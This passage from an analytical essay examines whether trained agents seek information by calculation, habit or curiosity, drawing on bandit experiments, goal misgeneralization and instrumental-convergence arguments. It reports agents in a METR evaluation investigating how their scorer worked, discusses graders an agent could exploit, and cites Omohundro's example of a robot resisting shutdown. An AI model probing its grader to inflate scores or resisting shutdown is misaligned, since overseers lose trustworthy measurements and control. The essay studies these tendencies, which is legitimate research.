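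The incident also cannot show that task reward taught the agents to behave this way. It occurred in an evaluation, after training, and METR did not investigate earlier incidents during training. Reinforcement learning could well have produced the behavior, because an agent that knows how its work is scored can earn more reward on almost any task. But the model could also have picked up the idea in pretraining, since people write a great deal about how exams and competitions are marked. General training for persistence might have been enough, given an impossible task and a group of other agents to work with.

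The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to determine, among other things, whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Researchers with access to saved copies of the model could give copies from before and after each run the same impossible task in the same closed test, and count how often each one starts looking into the scorer. If the behaviour became more common only after training on tasks where knowledge about the scorer had raised the reward, that would be strong evidence that task reward had taught it.

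## Is what emerges curiosity, or a calculation that looks like it?

Even if task reward did teach the OpenAI agents to investigate their scoring, we would not know exactly what they had learned. An agent that often looks for information might work out each time whether the answer is worth the effort. It might have a habit of looking in certain situations because doing so led to reward in training. Or it might want to know things, in the sense that it would give up some reward for an answer it could not use.

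In the eleven-armed bandit, a network might pull the informative arm because it calculates that the next four pulls will be better as a result, because it has learned to start every block that way out of habit, or partly because it wants the information itself. Each kind of network averages 20.55 over five pulls, so task reward gives no basis for favouring one over another in training.

### Why they are hard to tell apart

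We can redescribe any value-of-information calculation as a liking for information of exactly the right strength. One network could choose between an untried slot machine and a familiar one by calculating what it would do after a win and after a loss. Another could make the same choice by adding a bonus to the untried machine's average payment of 0.5. The bonus would be 0.056 with two pulls left, 0.091 with three, and zero on the last pull.

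We can tell curiosity from a calculation that looks like it only when the usefulness of information changes in a way that training did not cover. The table lists what we should expect from a pure case of each.

| Change | Calculation | Habit | Desire for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer can no longer improve any choice | Stops asking | Keeps asking | Keeps asking if the price is low enough |
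| A different arm becomes the informative one, and the agent can tell | Switches to the new arm | Keeps pulling the old arm | Switches to the new arm |
| Asking becomes more expensive | Stops when the price exceeds the expected gain | Keeps asking | Stops at a higher price |

A real agent could combine these. It could also miscalculate, and the error might look like a habit or a desire.

### Does an agent that needs information need to be curious?

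Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against inferring a drive of curiosity from an AI's investigative behaviour in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to people who hope that a superintelligent AI would share our love of discovery. They agree that an effective AI would have to investigate things it didn't understand, but say it wouldn't have to enjoy doing so. It could estimate how useful an answer was likely to be and investigate when the estimate was high enough. To such an AI, they say, a pill that made it feel curious would be like a drug that made people love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they need to drive to the store, and enjoying it wouldn't make them any better at buying groceries.

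Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI wouldn't need curiosity to make discoveries whose value can't be calculated in advance. Someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity might find treasure that no estimate would have led them to. But they say our sense of what is worth investigating comes from evolution, which kept the instincts that worked. An AI could study past cases and adopt a policy of checking odd patches of ground whenever that took little effort, without caring about them. This answers the objection that calculation would miss such finds, but it also makes it harder to test whether an agent is curious, because an agent with this policy would also look into things that had no visible use.

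They think calculation is the most likely outcome, though not a certain one. Language models might come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might also develop its own instincts about information.

Their main reasons are that calculation is the most efficient method and that an AI able to change itself would probably move towards it. Those reasons apply to a superintelligence but have little bearing on Wang and colleagues' network, which had 48 units of memory and could not redesign itself. A habit that suits the training tasks may be easier for such a network to learn than a calculation.

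Agents trained on task reward might even put no value on information for its own sake. An animal has to learn most things within one short life and cannot copy what it has learned into its young, but artificial agents can share experience by sharing weights. A designer could have each copy stick stubbornly to one guess about the world, then train on the results of them all. The population would explore thoroughly even if none of its members were curious. This argument seems right for an optimal agent, which would lose reward by seeking useless information. It is less convincing for agents that fall short of the optimum, especially if seeking useless information barely reduced their reward in training, or didn't reduce it at all.

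An agent that can plan well can plan to get information, but it has to learn to plan first, and a liking for anything new would help it learn. HyperX's bonuses helped in this way by keeping the agent on the mountain until it had learned to use the view. Noise, teachers and curricula got other agents to explore early on, so early exploration need not come from a desire in the agent. HyperX's agent kept climbing after the bonuses had faded, but climbing was still the best way to find the treasure. To test whether any liking for the view was left, researchers could put the treasure in plain sight at the start and check whether the agent still climbed.

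Part of the disagreement is about the word "curiosity". *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) defines it by how a system works. A curious agent predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves its predictions as it goes, keeps the improvements, and chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them. An agent that chooses its actions only for task reward does not qualify, however much it explores, so a pure value-of-information calculation is not curiosity. When researchers can't tell what is going on inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues would say that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it, not that it has none.

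### What the network remembers

Mikulik and colleagues did look inside. They had found that trained networks behave much like Bayes-optimal agents, and they wanted to know whether the two also work in the same way. On their bandits, the ideal agent remembers only each machine's wins and losses, while the network's memory is much larger, so a direct comparison is impossible. They used the following test instead:

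1. Let the trained network play, and give the ideal agent the same sequence of pulls and payments.
2. Record the state of each agent's memory after every pull.
3. Train another network, a translator, to turn one agent's memory states into the other's.
4. Measure how far the translated states are from the real ones, and how much the reward changes when the choices come from translated states.

If translation works in both directions, the two agents are carrying out equivalent computations. Translating the network's states into the ideal agent's worked well, and choices based on the result earned almost the same reward. Translating the other way worked less well. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores more information than the task requires. When predicting a coin, for example, an ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because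 only the totals matter. The network may be in a different state after each sequence, and the totals alone don't determine which.

The match between memory states is weaker evidence than it seems, because untrained networks often scored about as well on that measure in the bandit tasks. A large random network probably reacts differently to every history, so a translator can recover the totals from it even though the network has learned nothing. The match in reward is more informative, but different policies can earn the same reward.

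Even a perfect match with the ideal agent would not show that the network looks ahead. Mikulik and colleagues computed the ideal agent's Gittins indices beforehand, so during play it only has to look up the right choice for its current totals. A network could make the same choices by learning a similar table, which would be a very detailed habit.

The results do limit how strong a desire for information could be. A network that liked information more than its usefulness justified would try the worse-looking machine too often and lose reward. The trained networks earned almost the same reward as the ideal agent, so any such liking made little difference on these bandits.

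*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of tasks. Networks trained only on reward could play optimally without memory states equivalent to the ideal agent's. Networks that also learned to predict their next observations and rewards had memory states closer to the ideal agent's.

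One of Kuo and colleagues' tasks was the eleven-armed bandit, but without the separate signal for each reward that had made the answer easy to use in Wang and colleagues' version. Kuo and colleagues report that in difficult tasks that required seeking information, networks trained only on reward struggled, and only those also trained to predict learned the best policy. An agent may therefore fail to seek information because it has not learned to represent the answer, and an observer could easily mistake this for a lack of interest.

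### How an ideal agent treats the unknown

Suppose an agent can choose once between a box that gives no reward and an unfamiliar box that, as far as it knows, is equally likely to give a reward of −1, 0 or +1. Both have an expected reward of 0, so a Bayes-optimal agent has no preference between them. A curious agent would take the unfamiliar box, and a cautious one would avoid it. With repeated choices, the Bayes-optimal agent would try the unfamiliar box too, but only to earn more reward later.

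In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) use choices like this to explain why standard meta-RL produces agents that are neutral about the unknown. Training maximises average reward, so it gives an agent no reason to treat an unknown probability differently from a known one. They also note that such an agent acts as if it held beliefs about its task, but generally doesn't need to compute them. This neutrality depends on training reaching the optimum, which we can't assume for harder tasks.

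They then changed the training so that agents did respond to unfamiliarity itself. They trained several networks on familiar situations and gave a final agent only those networks' estimates of how good each action was. The estimates agreed in familiar situations and tended to disagree in new ones. The final agent learned to seek out unfamiliar options if disagreement had usually come with high payoffs in training, and to avoid them if it had usually come with low payoffs.

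Task reward can therefore attract an agent to the unknown without any exploration bonus. From outside, this would look like curiosity, but the agent may have learned only that unfamiliar things tend to bring high reward. A test for a desire for information has to rule this out by making the unfamiliar option's reward clear.

### When information stops being useful

*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Horizon Task, which psychologists use to vary how useful information is. A player has two slot machines, and the experimenter dictates the first four pulls, for example three on one machine and one on the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six. With only one, the player can't use anything it reveals. The first free choice follows the same kind of evidence in both versions, so any difference in that choice should come from the number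 of choices remaining.

In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained recurrent networks on this task using RL², limiting how much information the weights could hold. The networks chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices than when they had one. This is evidence against a simple habit of always trying the less familiar machine. But the networks had trained on both versions, so they could have learned a separate habit for each.

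The result does not rule out a desire for information either. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 1,392 people, and people are curious. A better sign of one would be an extra preference for the less familiar machine when only one choice remained. Binz and Schulz focused on the difference between the two versions, which cannot show a preference that is equally strong in both.

They also found that capacity affected how a network explored. On another task with two machines, the networks with the least capacity made noisy choices based mainly on average payments. Networks with more capacity explored in a way closer to Thompson sampling, and those with the most also slightly preferred uncertain machines. The reward was the same in every case, so we can't infer how an agent explores from what it was trained to maximise.

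Language models provide some more direct evidence. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated stock control, delivery routes and negotiations, rewarding only the final outcome. They then tested it on an unfamiliar kind of task, where it could inspect up to 14 options for a fee before claiming one. Before this training, the model found an option worth 93.29 early on but inspected all the others anyway. The inspections cost 134, leaving it with a loss of 40.71. After training, it stopped after eight inspections costing 27, claimed the same option and came out 66.29 ahead.

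The six inspections it skipped would have cost about 18 each on average, so the next one would typically have had to reveal an option worth more than 111 to break even. The trained model wrote that more scouting would only lower its total unless it found something far better, which it described as unlikely. This is value-of-information reasoning, and it led the model to gather less information. However, Shen and colleagues chose this pair of runs as an illustration, and the model's average score on such tasks rose only from 0.310 to 0.376.

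The earlier run also shows that excessive searching doesn't prove a desire for information. The model wrote that it was checking in case it had missed a better option, so it may just have overestimated its chances of finding one.

The same caution applies to agents that use search engines. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often run searches that do not improve their answers, and that reasoning models and research agents do this more. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes similar behaviour in agents trained on the correctness of their final answers. But if only the answer affects the reward, a useless search may not lower the reward, and an agent that is only calculating has no reason to avoid it.

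Other agents ignore very useful information. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions where agents working on computer tasks were likely to find them. In one set of tasks, the agent could run a command that returned the full solution. gpt-oss-120b saw a description of this command in 97.54% of its attempts but used it in 0.53%.

An agent that calculated well should have used the command, and a curious one should at least have tried it, so habit seems a better explanation than either. In another set of tasks, giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to examine a solution they had already come across. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the agents went straight to using the tool in familiar ways. More reasoning helped in some tasks, which suggests that agents could sometimes overcome such habits by thinking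 for longer. Some may also have left the solution alone because using it seemed like cheating. These were older open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

### A test with useless information

The eleven-armed bandit could provide a clearer test, because we can make its information useless without changing the rest of the task. With five pulls, using one on the informative arm stops being worthwhile when the target arm's reward is below 1.18. If that reward is 1, using the informative arm lowers the agent's total reward by 0.45.

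Lowering the target's reward after training would not show whether Wang and colleagues' network is curious or calculating. The target's reward was always 5 in training, so even a network that calculated perfectly would predict 5 and gather information. The agent needs to see the target's reward at the start of each block and to have learned what that number means. But if it had trained on five-pull blocks with a low target reward, it could have learned a rule for exactly those blocks instead of calculating.

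One solution is to train on some combinations of reward and block length and test on others. With two pulls, asking is worthwhile only if the target's reward is above 1.64. Training could include two-pull blocks with any reward from 1 to 5, but five-pull blocks only with rewards above 1.4. The agent would learn that asking is sometimes a waste, though never in a five-pull block. The test would use five-pull blocks with rewards between 1 and 1.4.

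An agent that calculates should stop asking when the pay falls below about 1.18. An agent with a habit of asking in every five-pull block would carry on down to 1. If an agent values the answer itself as much as a reward of c, it should keep asking until the pay falls below

1.18 − 0.4c

Where it stops therefore measures how strong its desire is. If it stops at 1.10, the answer is worth 0.2 to it. If the answer is worth more than 0.45, it will ask even when the reward for the target is 1.

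These thresholds assume that the agent values all five pulls equally. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used, an agent that calculates should stop asking at 1.30. An agent trained with that discount factor would be asking too often if it continued down to 1.18.

An agent that still asks when asking gives a reward of 1 could have either a strong desire for information or a habit of asking. Increasing the reward it gives up by asking would help separate the two, because an agent acting on desire would stop once it had to give up too much, while one acting on habit would continue. The agent would need some experience of different reward gaps in training, or it might not understand the change. Adding an arm that gives the same low rewards but no information would also help. If the agent pulls this arm as often as the informative one, it is probably making random mistakes.

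Amayuelas and colleagues propose a similar test: whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions with similar task value. Task value has to include later reward, since an agent that calculates will also prefer the more informative of two actions with the same immediate reward. In the five-pull bandit without discounting, asking and searching have the same total value when the target's reward is 1.18. The preference must also disappear when researchers remove the agent's internal reward for learning. This requirement is hard to apply to an agent trained on task reward alone, because its designers never gave it a separate reward for learning to remove.

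No published experiment appears to have tested whether a meta-trained agent wants information for its own sake by letting it give up reward for information it can't use. Language models could take such a test without special training, because a prompt can state the rules, the target's reward and the number of pulls. The prompt should also make clear that nothing from the game will be useful later, since a model that expected otherwise could have a good reason to ask. Researchers could first check that the model can work out the best choice, then compare copies from before and after reinforcement learning. If only the later copy gave up reward for the answer when the target's reward was 1, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. If both did, the preference more likely came from pretraining, since people often write about things they want to know for no practical reason.

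## Can gathering information become something the agent wants for itself?

Nobody has yet shown that a meta-trained agent wants information for its own sake, but training could plausibly produce one that does. Estimating the value of information takes planning, memory and accurate beliefs, and a limited agent may do it badly. If information is usually useful in the training tasks, an agent that simply wants it may earn more task reward than one that miscalculates its value, and training on task reward would then favour wanting it.

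### When the best reward differs from the goal

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise by separating the reward an agent learns from and the standard by which we judge it. They call the standard fitness, by analogy with evolution. The optimal reward function is

r* = argmax_r E_env[ E_h[ F(h) ] ]

where r is a possible reward function, env is an environment the agent might live in, h is everything that happens in its life if it learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The agent's memory, learning method and lifespan stay fixed. Fitness itself is one of the possible rewards, so the best reward can never do worse than fitness, but it may do better.

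It did much better in an experiment with a simulated bird. Three dead-end corridors open onto a shared passage, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. The bird sees the worm only when they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The bird plans its moves carefully, but it assumes its current observation contains everything relevant, so it can't take account of where it has already looked.

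With a reward for eating and nothing else, the bird ate about one worm in its life. It expected food where it had found food before, and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5 on average. The best reward Singh and colleagues found led to 408.7. It gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to the term

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The term is 0 for an action it has only just taken and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago, so the bird kept checking places it had not visited lately.

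A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would not need this term. It could always try the nearest unchecked corridor and eat a worm about every 8.7 steps, or roughly 1,150 in its life. The liking for neglected places therefore made up for some, but far from all, of what the bird lost by having no memory. Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations.

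The other experiment shows a preference that becomes useful much later. An agent lives in a grid with two boxes, which contain food only in the second half of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger slightly less when the agent was beside a half-open box (−0.01) than at any other time (−0.05). This difference was enough to make the agent practise finding and opening boxes long before they contained food.

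These results depend on the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that a creature which fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, and that also wanting food or sex helps only creatures that understand less. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a superintelligence would not need curiosity, but it gives a reason to expect something like curiosity in weaker agents.

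### An outer loop that wrote its own reward

Singh and colleagues included the term for neglected places in their list of possible rewards, so the search only had to find its weight. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, let training invent the reward. They used a recurrent network that reads the history of an agent's life and outputs a number after each step. Training went as follows:

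1. A new agent starts with random weights and a new task. Its lifetime consists of many episodes on that task, much like a task block, except that the agent's weights keep changing.
2. The agent learns only from the numbers that the reward network outputs. It does not learn directly from the task reward.
3. The outer loop adjusts the reward network to raise the task reward that agents collect over their whole lifetimes.

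The outer loop's objective has no term for novelty or information. In one experiment, the agent moves around a room with three objects. In each lifetime, object A has a fixed reward between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. B is never worth visiting. C is the safe choice, averaging 0.25, while A averages 0 but might be the best of the three.

Trying A instead of C loses 0.25 on average. If the agent then chooses the better of the two, it averages 0.396 per episode, 0.146 more than if it always chose C. Trying A is therefore worthwhile if at least two episodes remain afterwards.

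The learned reward led agents to do almost this. In the first episode, it was highest for going to A. In the second, it favoured C if the agent had already tried A, and A if the agent had tried C. From the third episode on, it favoured the better of the two, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. The agent could not carry what it had found from one episode to the next, so the reward network had to retain that information. When Zheng and colleagues gave the network only the current step instead of the whole history, performance dropped sharply. Training the network on reward from single episodes also made it worse at this task, because a visit to a bad A then counted only as a loss.

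The network had learned something closer to a goal than to a set of movements. The reward it produced still worked for new agents whose left/right and up/down actions were reversed, and for agents with a different learning algorithm. RL² did badly when its actions were reversed, because it had learned particular ways of moving.

So an outer loop that optimizes only task reward can produce an agent that finds exploring rewarding in itself. But Zheng and colleagues built a learned reward function into their setup and started every agent from random weights, so that function was the only way to pass knowledge from one lifetime to the next. Ordinary agents have no such component. An RL² network can store what it learns about exploring anywhere in its weights, and not necessarily as a desire. It also did better than the agents with a learned reward when the actions stayed the same, so good exploration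 did not require a separate desire.

The learned reward also stopped encouraging exploration when it was no longer useful. In another task, the agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight back to it. A count bonus and a prediction-error bonus kept drawing agents elsewhere. Needless exploring lowered task reward, so the outer loop would tend to discourage it. A desire for useless information could still survive where the agent can't tell that the information is useless.

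### Animals that pay for useless news

Animals come closer to wanting information for itself, since evolution has shaped what their brains treat as rewarding. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave macaque monkeys varying amounts of water and found that they sought advance information about how much was coming. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a follow-up in which monkeys chose among three targets. The first always led to a symbol that revealed the size of the reward, the second did so half the time, and the third led only to meaningless symbols. The monkeys strongly preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, although knowing the size in advance could not get them any more water.

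*Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* tested whether monkeys in a similar task wrongly believed that looking at the symbol earned them the water. They seem to have understood that it did not. They started licking in anticipation just before the water was due, not when they uncovered the symbol. When an earlier symbol had already settled the outcome, they licked about as much whether or not they looked at the later one.

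Some animals will give up food for such information. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* reports that pigeons choose an option that averages two food pellets and comes with a signal about the outcome over one that always gives three. People will spend money or effort to learn the result of a lottery they can no longer affect. *When knowledge hurts* found that they will also accept pain for information they can't use.

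A rival explanation is that animals want information so that they can enjoy looking forward to a reward they know is coming. But *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* found that, for all the monkeys and many of the people tested, the value of information rose more with uncertainty about the reward than with the reward's expected size. This is easier to explain if the animals and people wanted to resolve the uncertainty, although a theory in which surprise makes anticipation more pleasant might also predict it.

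Another possibility is that each animal learns the preference because information has led to food in the past. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this for exploration in general. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it brings rewards. And a preference learned this way fades if food stops following, while the appeal of exploring does not. The second reason would not help with a trained network with frozen weights, because a learned preference would not fade there either.

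In the wild, an animal that learns whether food is coming can usually use this information, for example by leaving to look elsewhere. Animals in the laboratory experiments can't use it but still prefer to have it, as we would expect if evolution had favoured a general liking for information. This preference is weaker evidence about artificial agents, which may have nothing that corresponds to an animal's built-in rewards.

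### Could curiosity explain all exploration?

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, go further and propose that curiosity is a sufficient motive for all exploration. On their view, an animal does not explore in order to earn more later. It has two independent goals, reward and learning, and pursues whichever is currently worth more. In the simplest version, it seeks reward at time t if

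R_(t−1) ≥ E_(t−1) − η

and otherwise seeks information. R is the last reward, E is the value of the last piece of information, and η is a threshold they call boredom. E depends on how much an observation changes the animal's memory, so it shrinks as there is less left to learn. The threshold stops the animal from chasing trivial details or random noise.

In simulated bandits, their agent earned about as much as agents with standard exploration methods, and sometimes slightly more. It did much better on a deceptive bandit whose rewards declined for the first 20 steps, where the other methods did little better than chance. It also lost less when its settings were badly tuned. An agent can therefore do well on some tasks without calculating how much reward information will bring, and training on such tasks would do little to make it start.

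But the rule has to compare information with reward, and they have no common unit. An answer that picks out one of ten equally likely possibilities carries 3.3 units of information with base-2 logarithms and 2.3 with natural logarithms. An agent with η = 0 choosing between that answer and a reward of 3 would seek the information on the first scale and take the reward on the second. Something therefore has to determine how much reward counts as equal to a unit of information. Peterson and Verstynen assume that information and reward matter equally for survival, and suggest that boredom is tuned to suit the environment. If evolution does the tuning, animals may explore purely out of curiosity, but how curious they are depends on how much exploring helped their ancestors. The simulations also don't show that task reward would produce curiosity in an artificial agent, since Peterson and Verstynen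 built the curiosity in.

### Collecting more keys than there are chests

For agents with neither built-in curiosity nor a slot for a learned reward, the closest evidence concerns a means to reward other than information. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for opening each chest but not for picking up keys, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

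The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Sometimes it left the remaining chests unopened and tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal may be easier to learn because the agent comes across keys more often than it earns rewards. The agent clearly pursues a means beyond the point where it is useful, but it is less clear that it wants keys, because a habit of heading for any visible key would look the same.

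Another of their experiments shows that looking inside a network may not reveal what the agent will pursue, even when one component estimates how good each situation is. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of a level. One component of the agent chose actions and another, the critic, estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there.

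*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found something similar with shields. Agents collected apples while avoiding monsters, and a shield destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps kept collecting shields in longer episodes, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100 steps had also experienced times when no monsters were left, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

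In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this experience an agent needs. They rebuilt the keys task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes had spare keys. Their theory suggests that when such mazes are rare, the mistake lowers the average score so little that training may stop before correcting it. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of mazes have spare keys, even complete failure in those mazes lowers the average by at most 0.01.

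They also tried choosing mazes where the agent's score fell furthest below the best possible. When a program calculated the best score exactly, the strongest of these methods worked even if only one maze in 100,000 had spare keys. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done there.

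The same thing could happen with information as with keys if looking things up were nearly always useful in training. A similar remedy would be to include enough tasks in which the agent already knows what it needs, and to make useless searches reduce its reward.

### How much a small confusion can cost

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that valuing a means even slightly for its own sake can lead to the worst possible outcome. Its example has three states, with a reward of 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and a large reward M in the terminal state. From the common state, the agent can stay or try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. From the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the terminal state, which sends it back to the common state.

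Suppose that M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.97

per step on average. Now suppose that the agent's reward function mistakenly gives 5 for being in the instrumental state. Staying there earns 5 per step by this measure, while continuing round the loop earns only about 1.03, because the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. The agent therefore stays in the instrumental state for good, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any mistaken reward above 0.99, or about 1% of M, has the same effect.

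Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make this possible. The agent can't often return to the states that are truly rewarding, and it can easily return to a state that is useful as a means but has little reward of its own. In their example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to use a ladder to get a key. Its reward function, learned from human choices, rewarded progress as well as success, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

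The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues study reward functions that people write or that a system learns from people's choices. They do not show that training on a correct reward would make an agent confuse means with ends. If it did, an agent acting on that confusion could fail in the same way.

This risk is somewhat lower for information, because an agent can learn the same fact only once, whereas it can stand on a ladder forever. The risk is greater if the agent comes to like the act of investigating. In Denil and colleagues' block task, answering ends the episode. With γ = 0.95, an agent that is certain of the answer loses 0.05 by waiting one more step. If it valued each poke at more than 0.05, it would keep poking until close to the time limit, even with nothing left to learn. Kong and colleagues' textbook bonus avoids this problem, because the model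 can earn it only once for each proof.

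## Does this show that instrumental drives arise whether or not designers build them in?

An agent can persistently seek information solely because it helps the agent get something else. Some AI safety researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek resources and survival for the same reason. Emergent exploration lets us test part of this prediction in trained agents. How much it supports the rest depends on how closely survival and resources resemble information.

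### Where knowledge falls on the lists

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that they will try to understand and improve themselves, make their goals explicit and protect those goals from change, keep themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. For example, a chess robot has a reason to resist being turned off because it would win no more games.

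This list covers information gathering only as part of self-improvement. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a system that can rewrite itself first studies itself in detail, because a careless change could spoil everything it does afterwards. It also has a strong reason to learn faster, since the benefit lasts for the rest of its existence.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain "convergent" instrumental goals because achieving them would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom names self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. He puts information under cognitive enhancement, and expects agents to value many kinds of it because it improves their decisions. He also notes that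 an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. The need for cognition can also fall over time, as it does for a sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many different goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An agent that calculates the value of information therefore fits the thesis without being curious.

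A habit of looking for information may also count as an instrumental drive. *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, says that a system could learn to acquire computing power simply because training reinforced whatever it was doing when it had more. But an agent with only a habit may not recognise a new means to its goal, whereas one that understands why information helps could apply the same reasoning to money or passwords.

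### From exploration to the wider claim

The argument from emergent exploration to instrumental drives in general goes roughly as follows:

1. When an agent is uncertain about its situation, information raises its expected reward for most goals.
2. Training on task reward finds policies that take advantage of this.
3. Trained agents will therefore seek information even if nothing in their reward pays them for it.
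4. Resources, access and survival are also useful for most goals, so trained agents will seek those as well.

Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit experiment is a small, clear example of the first three steps. Their network, trained only on task reward, learned to give up immediate reward for information.

If information is free, the claim that it helps with most goals is nearly a theorem. If it isn't free, it may be useful to have but not rational to pursue, a distinction Gallow (2024) draws in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, the informative arm in the eleven-armed bandit always reveals the target, but over five pulls an agent should use it only if the target's reward is more than 1.18.

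Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support the argument's alarming conclusions. In reinforcement learning, raising expected reward is a natural candidate, but we still have to choose what to compare an action with. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco, which gets the traveller closer to San Francisco than staying at home does, but is a bad plan if the same flight is available elsewhere for $400. Gathering information likewise has to be worth more than the best alternative use of the agent's time.

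Bostrom describes an agent whose desire for information has no natural limit. It wants exactly 32 paperclips, and after making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32, acquiring more resources to run more checks. He specifies that the agent has nothing better to do and that using the resources has no relevant downside for it. A small penalty for each check changes the result. Suppose that success is worth 1, that the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded, and that each check finds and fixes nine in ten of the remaining errors. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected reward and the second adds 0.0009. If each check also reduces its reward by 0.001, the agent should check once and stop.

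### Tasks that designers choose

Training often fails to produce an agent that explores, even when exploring would earn more reward, as happened in Norman and Clune's dark room. Such failures weaken the claim that task reward will produce information-seeking in any particular training run. They are less reassuring about training in general, because designers usually respond to an agent's failure at a task by changing the curriculum, the noise or the starting model until it succeeds.

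A more basic objection is that designers do build exploration in, through the tasks they choose. Wang and colleagues included an arm that reveals the answer. Bauer and colleagues hid rules from AdA and kept them the same for several episodes. When Lange and Sprekeler used short blocks or noisy rewards instead, the same training method produced networks that never explored. To say that a drive appears by default, we need to know which tasks count as the default, and no neutral set of tasks exists. Gallow has a similar difficulty. He can define a probability distribution over everything an agent might want, but he knows of no natural way to define one over every decision it might face.

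But designers who want a useful general agent may not have much choice about whether to reward information gathering. Such an agent has to cope with situations whose details nobody could supply in advance, so its training tasks will reward finding those details out. Software that repairs other people's code, for example, has to work on code it has never seen, and it will do better if it reads the relevant files before changing them. Similarly, a research assistant has to look for answers it doesn't already know.

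This reply works better for information in general than for any particular kind. A coding agent has to read code, but it doesn't have to find out how its grader works. Knowing that helps only if the agent can use it to raise its score, which depends on how well the designers made the grader. Even if designers can't train a useful agent that seeks no information, they may still have a good deal of control over what information it learns to seek.

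### Survival and resources need conditions of their own

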